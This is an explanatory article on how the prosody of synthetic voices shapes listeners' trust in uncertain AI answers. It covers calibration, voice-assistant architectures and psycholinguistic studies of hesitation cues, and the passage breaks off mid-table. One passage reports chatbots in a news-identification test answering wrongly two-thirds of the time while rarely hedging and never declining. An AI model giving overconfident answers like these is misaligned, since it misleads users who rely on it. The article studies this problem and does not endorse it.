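# Synthetic speech prosody and trust in uncertain AI answers

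## What it means for a spoken AI answer to sound confident

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken questions aloud. Many of the answers now come from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, including people who only dictate. Speech consists of words and prosody, which is the pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality of the speech. Listeners use prosody, among other cues, to judge how sure a person is. A synthetic voice also has prosody, but nothing guarantees that it varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

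Suppose a user asks a voice assistant what day Christmas falls on in 2026, and it answers Friday. The user then asks when the village pharmacy opens that morning, and it answers ten o'clock. The system assigns a 98% probability to the first answer being right and 55% to the second, but it speaks both in the same brisk, level tone, with no pause and no "probably". The user can't hear that the second answer is less certain, and plans the morning around it.

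### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" covers three things in this example. Model confidence is the probability that a system assigns, or can be made to assign, to its answer being right (here 98% and 55%). It implies no feeling of certainty. Researchers can compute it, for instance, from the probabilities that the model gives to competing answers. Expressed confidence is how much certainty the words and voice of an answer convey, and it is the same for Christmas and the pharmacy. Perceived confidence is how certain the listener takes the speaker to be.

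Any two of these can differ, and a gap between model confidence and expressed confidence often shows in the words alone. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) describes a test from March 2025 in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used hedges such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. The test did not record model confidence, so the model may have assigned a high probability to some of its wrong answers. Even so, its wording gave readers little warning of how often it was wrong.

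Expressed and perceived confidence differ because listeners have to interpret what they hear. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Tones of voice don't have dictionary definitions, so there is little reason to expect them to convey confidence more exactly.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence in its written answers and people's confidence in them. In the study, 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence figure. When the models' ordinary explanations were shown, participants' estimates matched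 the real accuracy much less closely than the models' confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions the main error was trusting the models too much. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" drew much lower estimates than those that opened with "I am sure". Longer explanations raised estimates, which is more troubling because they didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

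Strictly, Steyvers and colleagues measured how likely people thought an answer was to be right, which goes a step beyond perceived confidence. A listener can hear that a speaker is certain and still think the speaker is wrong. Asking listeners how sure a voice sounds can therefore give different results from asking how likely its answer is to be right, even for the same recording.

### What prosody consists of

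The components of prosody are pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality. The physical basis of pitch is the fundamental frequency (f0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which synthetic speech imitates. "It opens at ten" is a statement if the pitch falls on the last word, but it can pass for a question if the pitch rises. Timing covers the speed of speech, the length of individual words, and hesitation markers. These markers are audible signs of delay: silent pauses, drawn-out words, and filled pauses such as "uh" or "um". Voice quality is the character of the sound, for example breathy, creaky or tense. Engineers often describe it by jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in the length and strength, respectively, of successive vibrations.

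Speakers can convey certainty through pitch, timing, loudness, voice quality and disfluencies such as "uh" and "um". *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), which describes software for recognising hesitancy, distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies, which are observable, countable events. The software models the first four features directly because counting disfluencies misses gradual changes in how unsure somebody sounds. The distinction matters even more for a synthetic voice, because software can say "um" before the answer "ten" with no corresponding uncertainty in the system that found it.

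It can also adjust the components one at a time, which is very hard for a human speaker. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) used synthetic utterances with two settings each for pitch variation, loudness and duration, in all eight combinations, and asked listeners how sarcastic and how natural each one sounded. The same method could be used to study certainty. The same sentence about the pharmacy could be spoken more slowly or more flatly with every word unchanged, so any shift in a listener's judgement would be due to the voice.

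### How an assistant produces speech

There are two basic ways to build a talking assistant. In a chain, or cascade, one program transcribes the user's speech, an LLM writes a reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. The alternative is a single model that takes in audio and generates audio directly, as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode did.

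Uncertainty is lost when the LLM passes its text to the TTS system. While composing a reply, the model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. In the simplest case, "ten" might get 55%, "nine" 30%, and other hours the rest. The model then selects "ten", and the finished sentence contains no trace of the alternatives. The TTS system receives only "It opens at ten." It would have received the same text if the model had given "ten" 98%, so it has no basis for reading the two answers differently. Information about the doubt reaches the TTS system only if the LLM has put it into words ("I think it opens at ten") or a developer has arranged to send the probability separately.

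OpenAI's complaints about the chain mostly concern how it handles the user's speech, not the spoken answer. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that the sequence of models added delay and "ignored cues such as tone and pacing", and that a model working directly on audio keeps details that transcription destroys. But text carries just as little information about how the answer should sound. However, OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends the chain (as of November 2026) to anyone who wants to inspect or change the text between stages, and a developer who can do that could also add an instruction about how to read the answer.

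A single audio model computes both the answer and the sound of it, so its voice could in principle vary with its model confidence. Whether it does depends on training, and a network that has learned to sound pleasant and fluent may well sound that way in every answer.

The assistants of late 2026 do not fit neatly into either type. GPT-Live, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT Voice in July 2026, is a model that listens and speaks at the same time. It passes questions that need a search or longer reasoning to a second model, at launch GPT-5.5, and speaks the result when it arrives. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published in September, includes sample code for this step, in which the application prompts the second model to reply "in two short spoken sentences" and forwards the reply to the voice model as plain text. The old bottleneck therefore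 returns for the harder questions, where doubt is most likely to be worth hearing. In the same announcement, OpenAI tells developers to shape tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation begins, which sets a manner for the whole conversation. None of OpenAI's four accounts of its voice systems describes a voice that changes with the probability that a particular answer is right.

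Google has also moved to direct audio. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, its documentation for an earlier voice model, describes that model as "audio-to-audio". Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, announced a later model of the line on 2 December 2026, with more than 2,000 voices. The later model's main selling point is speed. By Google's figures, the first sound of a reply comes after 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the previous model's delay (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*).

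The speed of an answer also affects how confident it sounds. A person who has to think about the pharmacy usually takes longer to answer than one who knows, but developers of voice assistants try to remove delay wherever they can. Any delay that remains may have nothing to do with the question. Uberti and Malkani explain that a hold-up in the network or the model can become an audible pause, and that the audio software may stretch the sound slightly to cover a gap and then speed it up to catch up. A pause before "ten" may therefore sound like doubt when a poor connection caused it.

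### Believing an answer and acting on it

Credibility is how believable a listener rates a message or its source. Ulmer and colleagues, following work in psychology, trace it to the apparent reliability of the source and the plausibility of the content. A listener who has never been to the village can judge only the source's reliability, and the voice is part of the evidence for that.

Trust is an attitude towards the source, and reliance is acting on an answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what another will do. They insist that overreliance is a behaviour, in which a person accepts a wrong output or hands over a task that they should have kept. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time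 or effort. The user in the example may half doubt the assistant and still drive to the pharmacy at ten because nobody answers the phone there. Overtrust is more trust in an answer or a system than its accuracy warrants, and it can have no visible consequence for months if the answers happen to be right.

Experiments on text chat show that people's attitude to an AI's answer can differ greatly from what they do with it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in an LLM's replies and checked whether the errors appeared in the finished work of 77 participants. Some of those who relied on the LLM most first hesitated and asked follow-up questions, so a questionnaire at that point would have recorded healthy scepticism, but they then adopted the false information anyway.

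Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured whether people changed their answers to reasoning questions after talking to an LLM. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and an assistant's record made no reliable difference. Most spoken answers also come without feedback, or with feedback that arrives only after the user has acted on them.

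### Calibration and discrimination

The confidence that a model states or a listener perceives can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct answers, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers like the one about Christmas and 100 like the one about the pharmacy, and its percentages are accurate. Then 98 of the first group and 55 of the second are right, for a total of 153 right answers and 47 wrong ones. A listener who hears every answer in the same tone, and has learned from experience to put 76.5% on each, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because they trust the wrong answers as much as the right ones. Yet 45 of the 47 errors are in the pharmacy group, and the assistant had the information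 to flag that group as less reliable. A listener who instead puts 95% on every answer overtrusts the assistant on average, but their confidence is 3 points too low for the Christmas group and 40 points too high for the pharmacy group.

Researchers usually express discrimination as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The assistant's two confidence levels give an AUC of about 0.80, and its unvarying voice gives 0.5. These numbers are invented but close to real ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) find in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published values for LLMs on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own confidence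 had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about the reliability of an answer did not reach readers.

The loss is probably harder to repair in speech, because a listener has less to check an answer against. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which presents an audio and touch map for blind and low-vision readers, notes that these readers must take a spoken answer about a place on trust, and that checking it requires another person, another device or another trip. It cites earlier work on recognition software in which blind and low-vision participants who believed an output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right.

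An assistant that avoids the problem by staying silent whenever it is unsure also withholds many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a system that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. It would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. They argue for giving the doubtful answers and marking them as doubtful. Text can do this with a hedge, and speech could also use a confidence-tracking voice, a synthetic voice whose prosody varies with model confidence from answer to answer.

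Better marking of uncertainty does not automatically improve decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates improved in calibration and discrimination, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they had reason to doubt the model's. Similarly, the driver who hears that ten o'clock is a guess benefits only if they can check a website or go to another pharmacy.

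Two questions follow, and they need different evidence. The first is whether a confident voice causes overtrust, so that people believe or act on wrong answers they would have doubted in another voice or in print. The second is whether an assistant's voice should show doubt when the information available to its model gives reason for doubt.

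## How listeners judge from the voice whether a speaker knows

A confident voice can mislead people about an answer only if they treat the voice as evidence of what the speaker knows. People do treat human voices this way, and they have some reason to. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s by asking people factual questions, recording their answers and playing the recordings to others.

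The central measure in these experiments is the feeling of knowing, a person's sense of whether they know something, even if they can't currently recall it. Someone who can't name the capital of Switzerland may still be sure they would recognise it in a list. Researchers therefore ask speakers how likely they would be to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test. This rating is roughly the human counterpart of model confidence.

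### Questions, answers and hesitations

Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 questions each in conversation, such as which sport's teams compete for the Stanley Cup. The students then rated their feeling of knowing for every question and took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003) summarize the results in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*. Students with a weaker feeling of knowing took longer to answer, ended more often on a rising pitch, and more often added "uh", "um" or a face-saving remark. According to Smith and Clark, speakers show their doubt to avoid implying certainty they lack and to look less foolish if the answer turns out to be wrong.

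When students gave no answer, the pattern reversed, and the weaker their feeling of knowing, the faster they said "I don't know". Someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup can say so at once, but someone who is sure they will remember which sport it is for keeps trying before giving up. A delay is therefore a sign that the speaker is searching their memory, and what it implies about their knowledge depends on whether they then give an answer.

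Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated the experiment and added listeners, who judged from the recordings how much the speaker knew. The listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended with rising intonation. They gave higher ratings to an "I don't know" that came late, so hesitating didn't always lower a speaker's rating.

Swerts and colleagues used the same design in Dutch and filmed the speakers. Swerts and Krahmer later published a journal article on the subject, *Audiovisual prosody and feeling of knowing* (2005). Twenty colleagues and students at Tilburg University each answered 40 questions from an experimenter they could not see. Of the 800 replies, 704 were answers (575 right and 129 wrong) and 96 were non-answers. The researchers marked each reply for an initial delay, a filled pause and a high final pitch, without using the speakers' ratings. The table gives the average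 feeling of knowing, on a scale from 1 to 7, for replies with and without each cue.

| Cue | Answers with it | Answers without it | Non-answers with it | Non-answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5.24 | 6.54 | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| Filled pause | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| High final pitch | 6.08 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 2.85 |

In answers, all three cues were associated with a weaker feeling of knowing, delay most strongly and final pitch least, while in non-answers they were associated with a stronger one. The figures may understate the importance of final pitch because the researchers counted both the rise of a question and the rise people use in lists, which they found hard to tell apart. They also had too few replies to work out what each cue adds to the others. Speakers also used more words when they were less sure of an answer (a correlation of −0.34). Readers of LLM answers seem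 to assume the opposite, since Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments that longer explanations raised readers' confidence.

For the listening test, the researchers picked 60 replies, half of them answers, from the questions on which each speaker had given their highest and lowest ratings. Another 120 students judged these replies without hearing the questions. Students who heard only the sound gave an average of 4.89 out of 7 to replies from speakers with a strong feeling of knowing and 2.67 to the rest, a gap of 2.2 points. The gap was 1.5 points for students who watched the film in silence and 2.7 for those who had both sound and picture. A voice assistant with no face therefore lacks some of the cues that people offer each other, although sound alone produced most of the gap.

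### Whether "uh" and "um" are signals or symptoms

Psychologists disagree about why speakers say "uh" and "um". Some regard these sounds as involuntary symptoms of trouble planning what to say. Others think speakers choose them to tell the listener something.

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, go furthest in arguing that speakers choose to say "uh" and "um". They argue that both are English words of the same class as "oh" and "well", and that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a long one. Their main evidence is 3,904 of these sounds from British conversations, produced by speakers who didn't know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" only 29%. In Smith and Clark's experiment, the time from the end of the question to the answer averaged 8.83 seconds when the student said "um", 2.65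 seconds with "uh" and 2.23 with neither. The students seem to have estimated how long their search for an answer would take before they had finished it.

Clark and Fox Tree point out that the same contrast appears in answering machine messages: pauses followed "um" 69% of the time and "uh" 33%. Nobody can interrupt such a message, which counts against an older theory that people say "um" to stop others from interrupting. On their account, speakers use both sounds to announce a delay, not to say "I am unsure", and listeners work out the reason from the situation. At the end of an interview in one of the conversations, a woman says "now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer takes the sound as a request for help and supplies the title of the person she is to see next.

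These timings are also consistent with the view that hesitations are symptoms, since serious trouble might produce "um" and slight trouble "uh" without any decision by the speaker. In *Disfluency in dialogue*, Finlayson and Corley (2012) looked for more direct evidence of choice by comparing monologue with dialogue. If people hesitate for a listener's benefit, they should hesitate more in dialogue. The participants adapted their language in dialogue, for instance by using a less common name for an ambiguous picture after someone had mentioned it. But they hesitated no more often than in monologue, and in the same ways. Finlayson and Corley conclude that this rules out at least a straightforward version of the signal theory.

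The wider evidence on whether speakers hesitate strategically is mixed. Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2022), in *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, cite earlier research in which people hesitated more in dialogue than in monologue, though this may be because conversation is harder to plan. They conclude that speakers may hesitate both strategically and unintentionally, depending on the context. Listeners use the sounds as information in either case. In an experiment by Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010), listeners who heard "um" expected the speaker to mention something new, but a cough or sniffle of the same length did not have this effect. They expected something new to that particular speaker, so they were apparently reasoning about that person's difficulty.

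Whether "um" is a word or a symptom matters for machines. If it is a word, any speaker can use it honestly by following its convention, so a program could say "um" before a long delay just as it says "please wait". If it is a symptom, it is evidence only when its usual cause is present.

### Recovering the sound of certainty from random voices

In recordings of people answering questions, a speaker who slows down may also speak more softly and let the pitch rise, so it is hard to know which change a listener responded to. Using actors adds another problem, because an actor told to sound certain may sound dominant instead. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated*, avoided both problems by varying the voices at random. Their four studies had 115 listeners in all.

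Their method, reverse correlation, uses a listener's choices to infer which sound pattern the listener was looking for. The researchers took ten meaningless two-syllable words, such as "bazin" and "vizou", from one male and one female French speaker. They flattened the pitch and evened out the loudness and length, so that each word lasted 480 milliseconds. Software then randomly and independently altered the pitch, loudness and duration at five points in the word and joined the points smoothly. Pitch typically changed by a semitone, which is within the range of natural speech, and only three of the 115 listeners remarked that the voices were artificial. Listeners heard two altered versions of the same word from the same speaker and chose the one that sounded more certain.

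Because the alterations were random, the versions a listener chooses and rejects will have about the same average shape if the listener ignores prosody. If the chosen versions instead average a fifth of a semitone lower at the end of the word, then over enough pairs that difference can only come from the listener's preference for a low ending. The researchers calculated the difference between chosen and rejected versions at 12 points in the word for pitch and loudness and at five for duration. The resulting curves, called kernels, estimate the listener's inner template for a voice that sounds certain. A single choice reveals very little, so the 20 French speakers in the first study each judged 880 pairs. In another session, a week apart, they heard the same pairs and judged which speaker seemed to be lying. One person missed the second session, which left 19 to analyse.

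A word sounded certain if its pitch fell at the end, it began loudly and it went by quickly. Steady pitch and speed also helped. Listeners responded to how pitch and loudness changed over the word, and the average level of either did not predict their choices. Only the last two of the 12 pitch points differed reliably between the chosen and rejected versions. Listeners differed a good deal in their templates, for instance in how much weight they gave to loudness, but each listener's template was similar in both sessions.

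Honesty and certainty thus sounded much the same. Listeners who chose a version as more certain also judged it more honest in 61.4% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This overlap is stronger than it looks, because when the researchers secretly repeated some pairs within a session, listeners agreed with their own earlier choice only 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. Still, finding no reliable difference between two sets of curves from 19 people doesn't prove that the curves are the same, and the fall in pitch at the end of the word was not reliable for honesty alone.

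Goupil and colleagues found better support when they imposed the average patterns on the pseudo-words and played them to 40 more French speakers. They told half the listeners that the speakers were responding in a task of varying difficulty, and asked how certain each speaker was. Of these 20 listeners, 17 rated the patterns for "certain" and "honest" as more certain than those for "doubtful" and "lying", and none did the reverse. The researchers told the other 20 that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them took the unsure-sounding patterns as signs of lying, but seven took the sure-sounding ones that way, apparently because they expected a bluffer to feign confidence. The remaining five made no clear distinction.

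Few of the listeners could have explained their judgements. When the researchers asked the 40 listeners directly how a speaker sounds when certain, they agreed only that the voice is louder and lower in pitch. Their ratings didn't depend on these beliefs, and average pitch had made no difference in the first study.

The third study tested whether the pattern is specific to French by playing the same sounds to 22 English speakers and 21 Spanish speakers who had no exposure to French. Their ratings of certainty matched those of the French listeners. Twelve people with other first languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, gave similar ratings. This is good evidence that speakers of European languages agree, but weaker evidence that the pattern is universal. French, English and Spanish all use a rising pitch in many questions, so their speakers could have learned the same link between a rise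 and doubt.

The last study tested whether listeners notice the pattern without trying. The 40 French listeners did it before anyone had mentioned tone of voice to them. They heard six pseudo-words, then saw three on a screen and had to pick the one they had heard. They did slightly better with words spoken in an unsure or lying voice. Their average d′, a measure of how well people tell what they have heard from what they haven't, was 1.80 for these words and 1.68 for the others. The effect is small, but listeners might have been expected to do the opposite and filter out unreliable-sounding speech. An assistant that sounded unsure might therefore make its guesses more memorable, though Goupil and colleagues measured memory only over seconds and call for tests of longer retention.

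### Where the cues conflict

Studies in which people are told to sound confident or doubtful mostly agree with this pattern. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, list faster speech, greater loudness, shorter pauses and falling pitch as marks of confidence, both in how speakers talk and in what listeners respond to. They add that these cues have the same effects in synthetic speech.

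Average pitch is the main exception. Among the studies that Stokes and colleagues compare, Scherer, London and Wolf (1973) found that confident utterances had a higher pitch, while Jiang and Pell (2015) found that they had a lower one. Jiang and Pell (2017) found that listeners also judged lower-pitched speech to be more confident. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers sort their recordings. Ji, Hu and Jiang (2022) note in *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels* that some researchers group recordings by what the speaker was trying to express and others by how confident the recordings sounded to listeners. These groupings can differ because a speaker can fail to convey the intended confidence.

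Ji and colleagues studied a Chinese dialect in which the pitch of a syllable helps to determine which word it is. Four speakers said "This word is X" as if they were 100% certain, as if they were 50% certain, and neutrally. They repeated this for 20 vowels in two tones, one level and one moving, which gave 480 recordings. Average pitch was higher in the unsure versions than in the neutral ones, and the confident versions were louder. The speakers changed average pitch and loudness more on the level tone, and the range of pitch and loudness more on the moving tone. Four speakers are a narrow basis for conclusions about a dialect. A native speaker also kept whichever of two takes better conveyed the intended confidence, which favours stereotyped performances.

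Two further findings don't fit the pattern that Goupil and colleagues found. The Wuxi speakers drew out their vowels both when acting confident and when acting unsure. In earlier research on whole sentences, summarised by Ji and colleagues, the voices that listeners found most confident had the most varied pitch, whereas Goupil's listeners associated certainty with steady pitch. This difference may arise because a sentence, unlike a half-second pseudo-word, gives a speaker room to stress the important words.

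Goupil and colleagues think average pitch mainly conveys dominance, which actors may add when they try to sound certain, and which may then influence how listeners rate them. A previous study with a similar method and number of listeners found that lower pitch makes a voice sound more dominant, so the method can detect such effects. However, random alterations at five points in a word partly cancel out, so the word's average pitch would typically have moved by only about half a semitone. Ji and colleagues also cite research that manipulated speech directly and found that a lower pitch can make a speaker sound more confident. Listeners most likely judge how sure a speaker is of a particular answer from the rise or fall at the end of a phrase. A deep voice may add a general impression of confidence, but it does so for every answer alike.

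### How accurate listeners are

Listeners can respond consistently to a cue and still be wrong about the speaker. The experiments with random voices can't show whether listeners are right, because no one was ever sure or unsure of "bazin". The experiments with real answers can, but they involve two steps, one from the voice to the speaker's feeling of knowing and another from that feeling to whether the answer is correct.

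Listeners in Tilburg were good at judging from the voice how sure a speaker felt, rating the most and least confident replies 2.2 points apart on a seven-point scale. The test was easy, though, because they heard only the replies each speaker had felt most and least sure about. Everyday listening often requires finer distinctions. The results show only that listeners could tell strong feelings of knowing from weak ones. They can't show calibration, because a rating of 5 for "certain" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

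A speaker's feeling of knowing is a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right. In the same experiment, that feeling averaged 6.55 for right answers, 5.29 for wrong ones and 3.03 for non-answers, so people who answered wrongly felt more like those who answered correctly than those who gave up. A listener who could read the feeling perfectly would still believe many wrong answers. The ratings for wrong answers are high partly because speakers were rating whether they would recognise the right answer in a list, and someone who has just answered wrongly may correctly expect to do so.

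In the study by Swerts and colleagues, listeners judged how certain the speaker appeared, as they do in most research of this kind. The study did not compare these ratings with whether the answers were correct, although overtrust depends on that relation. Stokes and colleagues note that in the studies they review, too, listeners judge how confident a speaker sounds, not how certain the information is.

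### What effort does to a voice

Goupil and colleagues explain their results by treating the sound of doubt as a natural sign, which carries information whether or not anyone intends it to. They compare it to shivering, which shows that a person is cold.

Mental effort and stress tighten the vocal folds and make pitch more variable, and effort also makes speech slower and less even. Voices normally get lower and softer towards the end of an utterance, as the air pressure from the lungs drops, and effort disrupts this decline. Searching for an uncertain answer takes effort, so the argument is that an unsure speaker will tend to sound slower and less steady, with a voice that is less likely to fall at the end. Listeners' choices revealed the same pattern. Goupil and colleagues also cite evidence that speakers produce it when they have no audience, which suggests it is more likely a side effect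 of effort than an attempt to communicate uncertainty.

This account plausibly explains why the cues are informative, but not how listeners came to use them. People may have evolved a sensitivity to signs of effort, or they may learn in childhood that those who talk this way are often wrong. The argument also covers only some of the cues, because the pseudo-words contained no filled pauses. "Um" could therefore still be a word, as Clark and Fox Tree maintain, even if an unsteady pitch is a symptom.

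Natural signs can also mislead, because people can imitate them. People can shiver on purpose, and a liar can speak fast and let their pitch fall. Goupil and colleagues say this control partly explains why people are rather bad at detecting lies in the laboratory. A sure-sounding human voice is therefore imperfect evidence of knowledge, but it is still evidence, because people who are struggling for an answer often can't help showing it.

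Unlike a person, a TTS program needs no more effort to speak a guess than to speak a fact. Its voice may have the falling pitch and quick pace of someone who knows, but those come from its training and settings and would be the same if the answer were wrong. Delay might still track difficulty by accident, for example when an assistant passes a hard question to a slower model, but a poor connection can cause the same delay. If human cues are informative because effort produces them, a synthetic voice carries no such evidence unless its designers make its prosody depend on model confidence, and even then the cues could be only as informative as that confidence.

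Listeners are unlikely to discount the assistant's level voice on their own. Goupil and colleagues cite research in which people took deliberately neutral speech as a sign of certainty. When the assistant says without hesitation that the pharmacy opens at ten, its steady delivery is not evidence of whether the answer is right, but a listener used to human speakers will probably assume it knows.

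## How synthetic voices come to sound sure or unsure

TTS systems have mostly learned to speak from recordings of people reading aloud. Readers don't need to search for words, so these recordings contain few of the delays and "uhs" that reveal an unsure speaker. Dall, Tomalin and Wester (2016), in *Synthesising Filled Pauses*, wrote that the systems of the time rarely modelled filled pauses explicitly and so couldn't produce convincing ones.

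The text that reaches the voice is often smooth too. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which presents a model that answers speech directly with speech, includes instructions for adapting written answers for speech. The instructions are to use short clauses and a conversational flow, and to "prioritize spoken fluency over textual fidelity". They allow natural discourse markers, but the examples are "so", "in other words" and "for example", which suggest a speaker who is explaining something rather than struggling to remember it.

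### How fluent the default is

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, compared synthetic speech with the human speech it imitates. They produced 570 hours of simulated meetings, using scripts written by LLMs and voices that Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech system, had cloned from recordings of people speaking spontaneously. The synthetic speech ran at 180.9 words a minute, compared with 134.5 in the human recordings. Pauses between words took up 18.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% in the recordings, and pauses longer than 200 milliseconds came 15.6 times a minute instead of 44.5. The researchers had added filled pauses and repetitions to the scripts for realism, but the speech could still sound read aloud, which they attribute mainly to its uniform pacing.

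The TTS system may not have caused the whole difference. The people in the recordings were responding to a prompt alone, and they may have paused more than they would in a meeting. The software also made a short synthetic sample from each human recording and then used that sample to generate every turn, so some of the original rhythm may have been lost in the first step. Porada and colleagues used only one TTS system, and they expect the difference to shrink as such systems improve.

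*Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), a paper on telling synthetic voices from real ones, compares the two speaking the same sentence. It reports that real voices pause more often and more noticeably between certain words, and vary more in loudness.

Asking a system for slower speech doesn't necessarily bring the pauses back. *Beyond Two-stage Diffusion TTS* (2026) describes a test of two systems speaking at three-quarters speed. Grad-TTS stretched every sound evenly. Its sentences lasted 7.37 seconds on average, against 6.26 seconds for human recordings at normal speed, but contained only 0.02 seconds more silence. The other system, UDD, produced sentences of the same length with up to 0.71 seconds of silence, because it put much of the extra time into pauses.

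These measurements don't show that a fluent synthetic voice sounds confident, because nobody asked listeners how sure the voices sounded. Fast speech and short pauses make people sound more confident, but ratings of synthetic voices are mixed. A fluent voice lacks the usual signs of doubt, yet it doesn't necessarily sound as sure as a confident person. In a study in Freiburg, *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2024), 56 adults heard a synthetic voice give one-word answers. When the pitch fell and the answer contained no deliberate sign of doubt, they rated it 4.18 out of 5 for certainty on average. But in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen and Jiang, 2025), listeners heard cloned Mandarin voices as faster than the human originals but less confident, by about half a standard deviation in each case.

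### Adding signs of doubt

Wollermann and Lasarcyk (2007), in *Modeling and Perceiving of (Un)Certainty in Articulatory Speech Synthesis*, invented a telephone service that answered questions about next week's weather in German. They used an articulatory synthesiser, a program that simulates the vocal tract and vocal folds and gives researchers precise control over each feature of the sound. Answers meant to sound certain came after one second and had a falling pitch, while those meant to sound uncertain came after 2.2 seconds and ended on a rise. On a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), the median ratings from 38 students were 4 for the first kind of answer and 3 for the second.

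The researchers then tried to separate the cues with another 34 students. A rising pitch made the answers sound less certain. Adding a longer delay to the rise made no reliable difference, but when the voice also said "hmm", the median dropped to 2. The "hmm" may not account for the whole drop, because these answers also had more silence before them, 2.5 seconds in total.

In later experiments, a person asked a robot "What do you see?" and it named the fruit or vegetables in a picture with a single word, such as "bananas". Wollermann, Lasarcyk and colleagues tested how "uh" and silence affect such answers in *Disfluencies and uncertainty perception* (*DiSS2013 Proceedings*, 2013). The robot always waited one second. It then answered immediately, said "uh" first, stayed silent for four more seconds, or said "uh" and then stayed silent, which together also took four seconds. The 74 students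 rated answers with either the "uh" or the long silence as less certain than the plain answer, with no reliable difference between the two, although the "uh" lasted only 0.37 seconds. Answers with both sounded less certain than answers with either alone. The median naturalness rating was 3 out of 5 for every version, so none of these changes made the voice sound less natural. In a second study, a rising pitch had a stronger effect than a delay.

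Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues (2019) ran a series of experiments with 261 students on how certain a robot sounded. In a later experiment, they tested nine versions of the robot's answers on 36 students, using a silent pause, an "uh", a slight or strong rise in pitch, and various combinations of these. Their paper, *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis*, summarises the results as additive, meaning that combined cues made the robot sound less certain than single ones.

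Every version with at least one cue sounded less certain than the version with none, and the version with all three sounded less certain than any version with only one. But adding the pause to "uh" made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the rise to a pause and an "uh". The researchers tested 36 students and used a strict threshold to avoid chance findings across 30 comparisons, so they could easily have missed small effects. The results suggest that "uh" and rising pitch work better than a pause for making a synthetic voice sound unsure.

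### What "additive" means

Strictly, cues are additive if each one lowers the rating by a fixed amount, whatever other cues are present. The Freiburg study used the same robot answers and reported average ratings, so we can check whether this holds. The last column of the table gives the rating expected if it does. For example, the pause alone lowered the average by 0.97 points and "uh" alone by 1.70, so together they should lower it from 4.18 to about 1.5.

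| Cues in the robot's answer | Average rating (5 = certain) | Expected if effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | |
| Pause of four seconds | 3.21 | |
| Strong final rise | 2.73 | |
| "Uh" | 2.48 | |
| "Uh" and pause | 2.14 | 1.5 |
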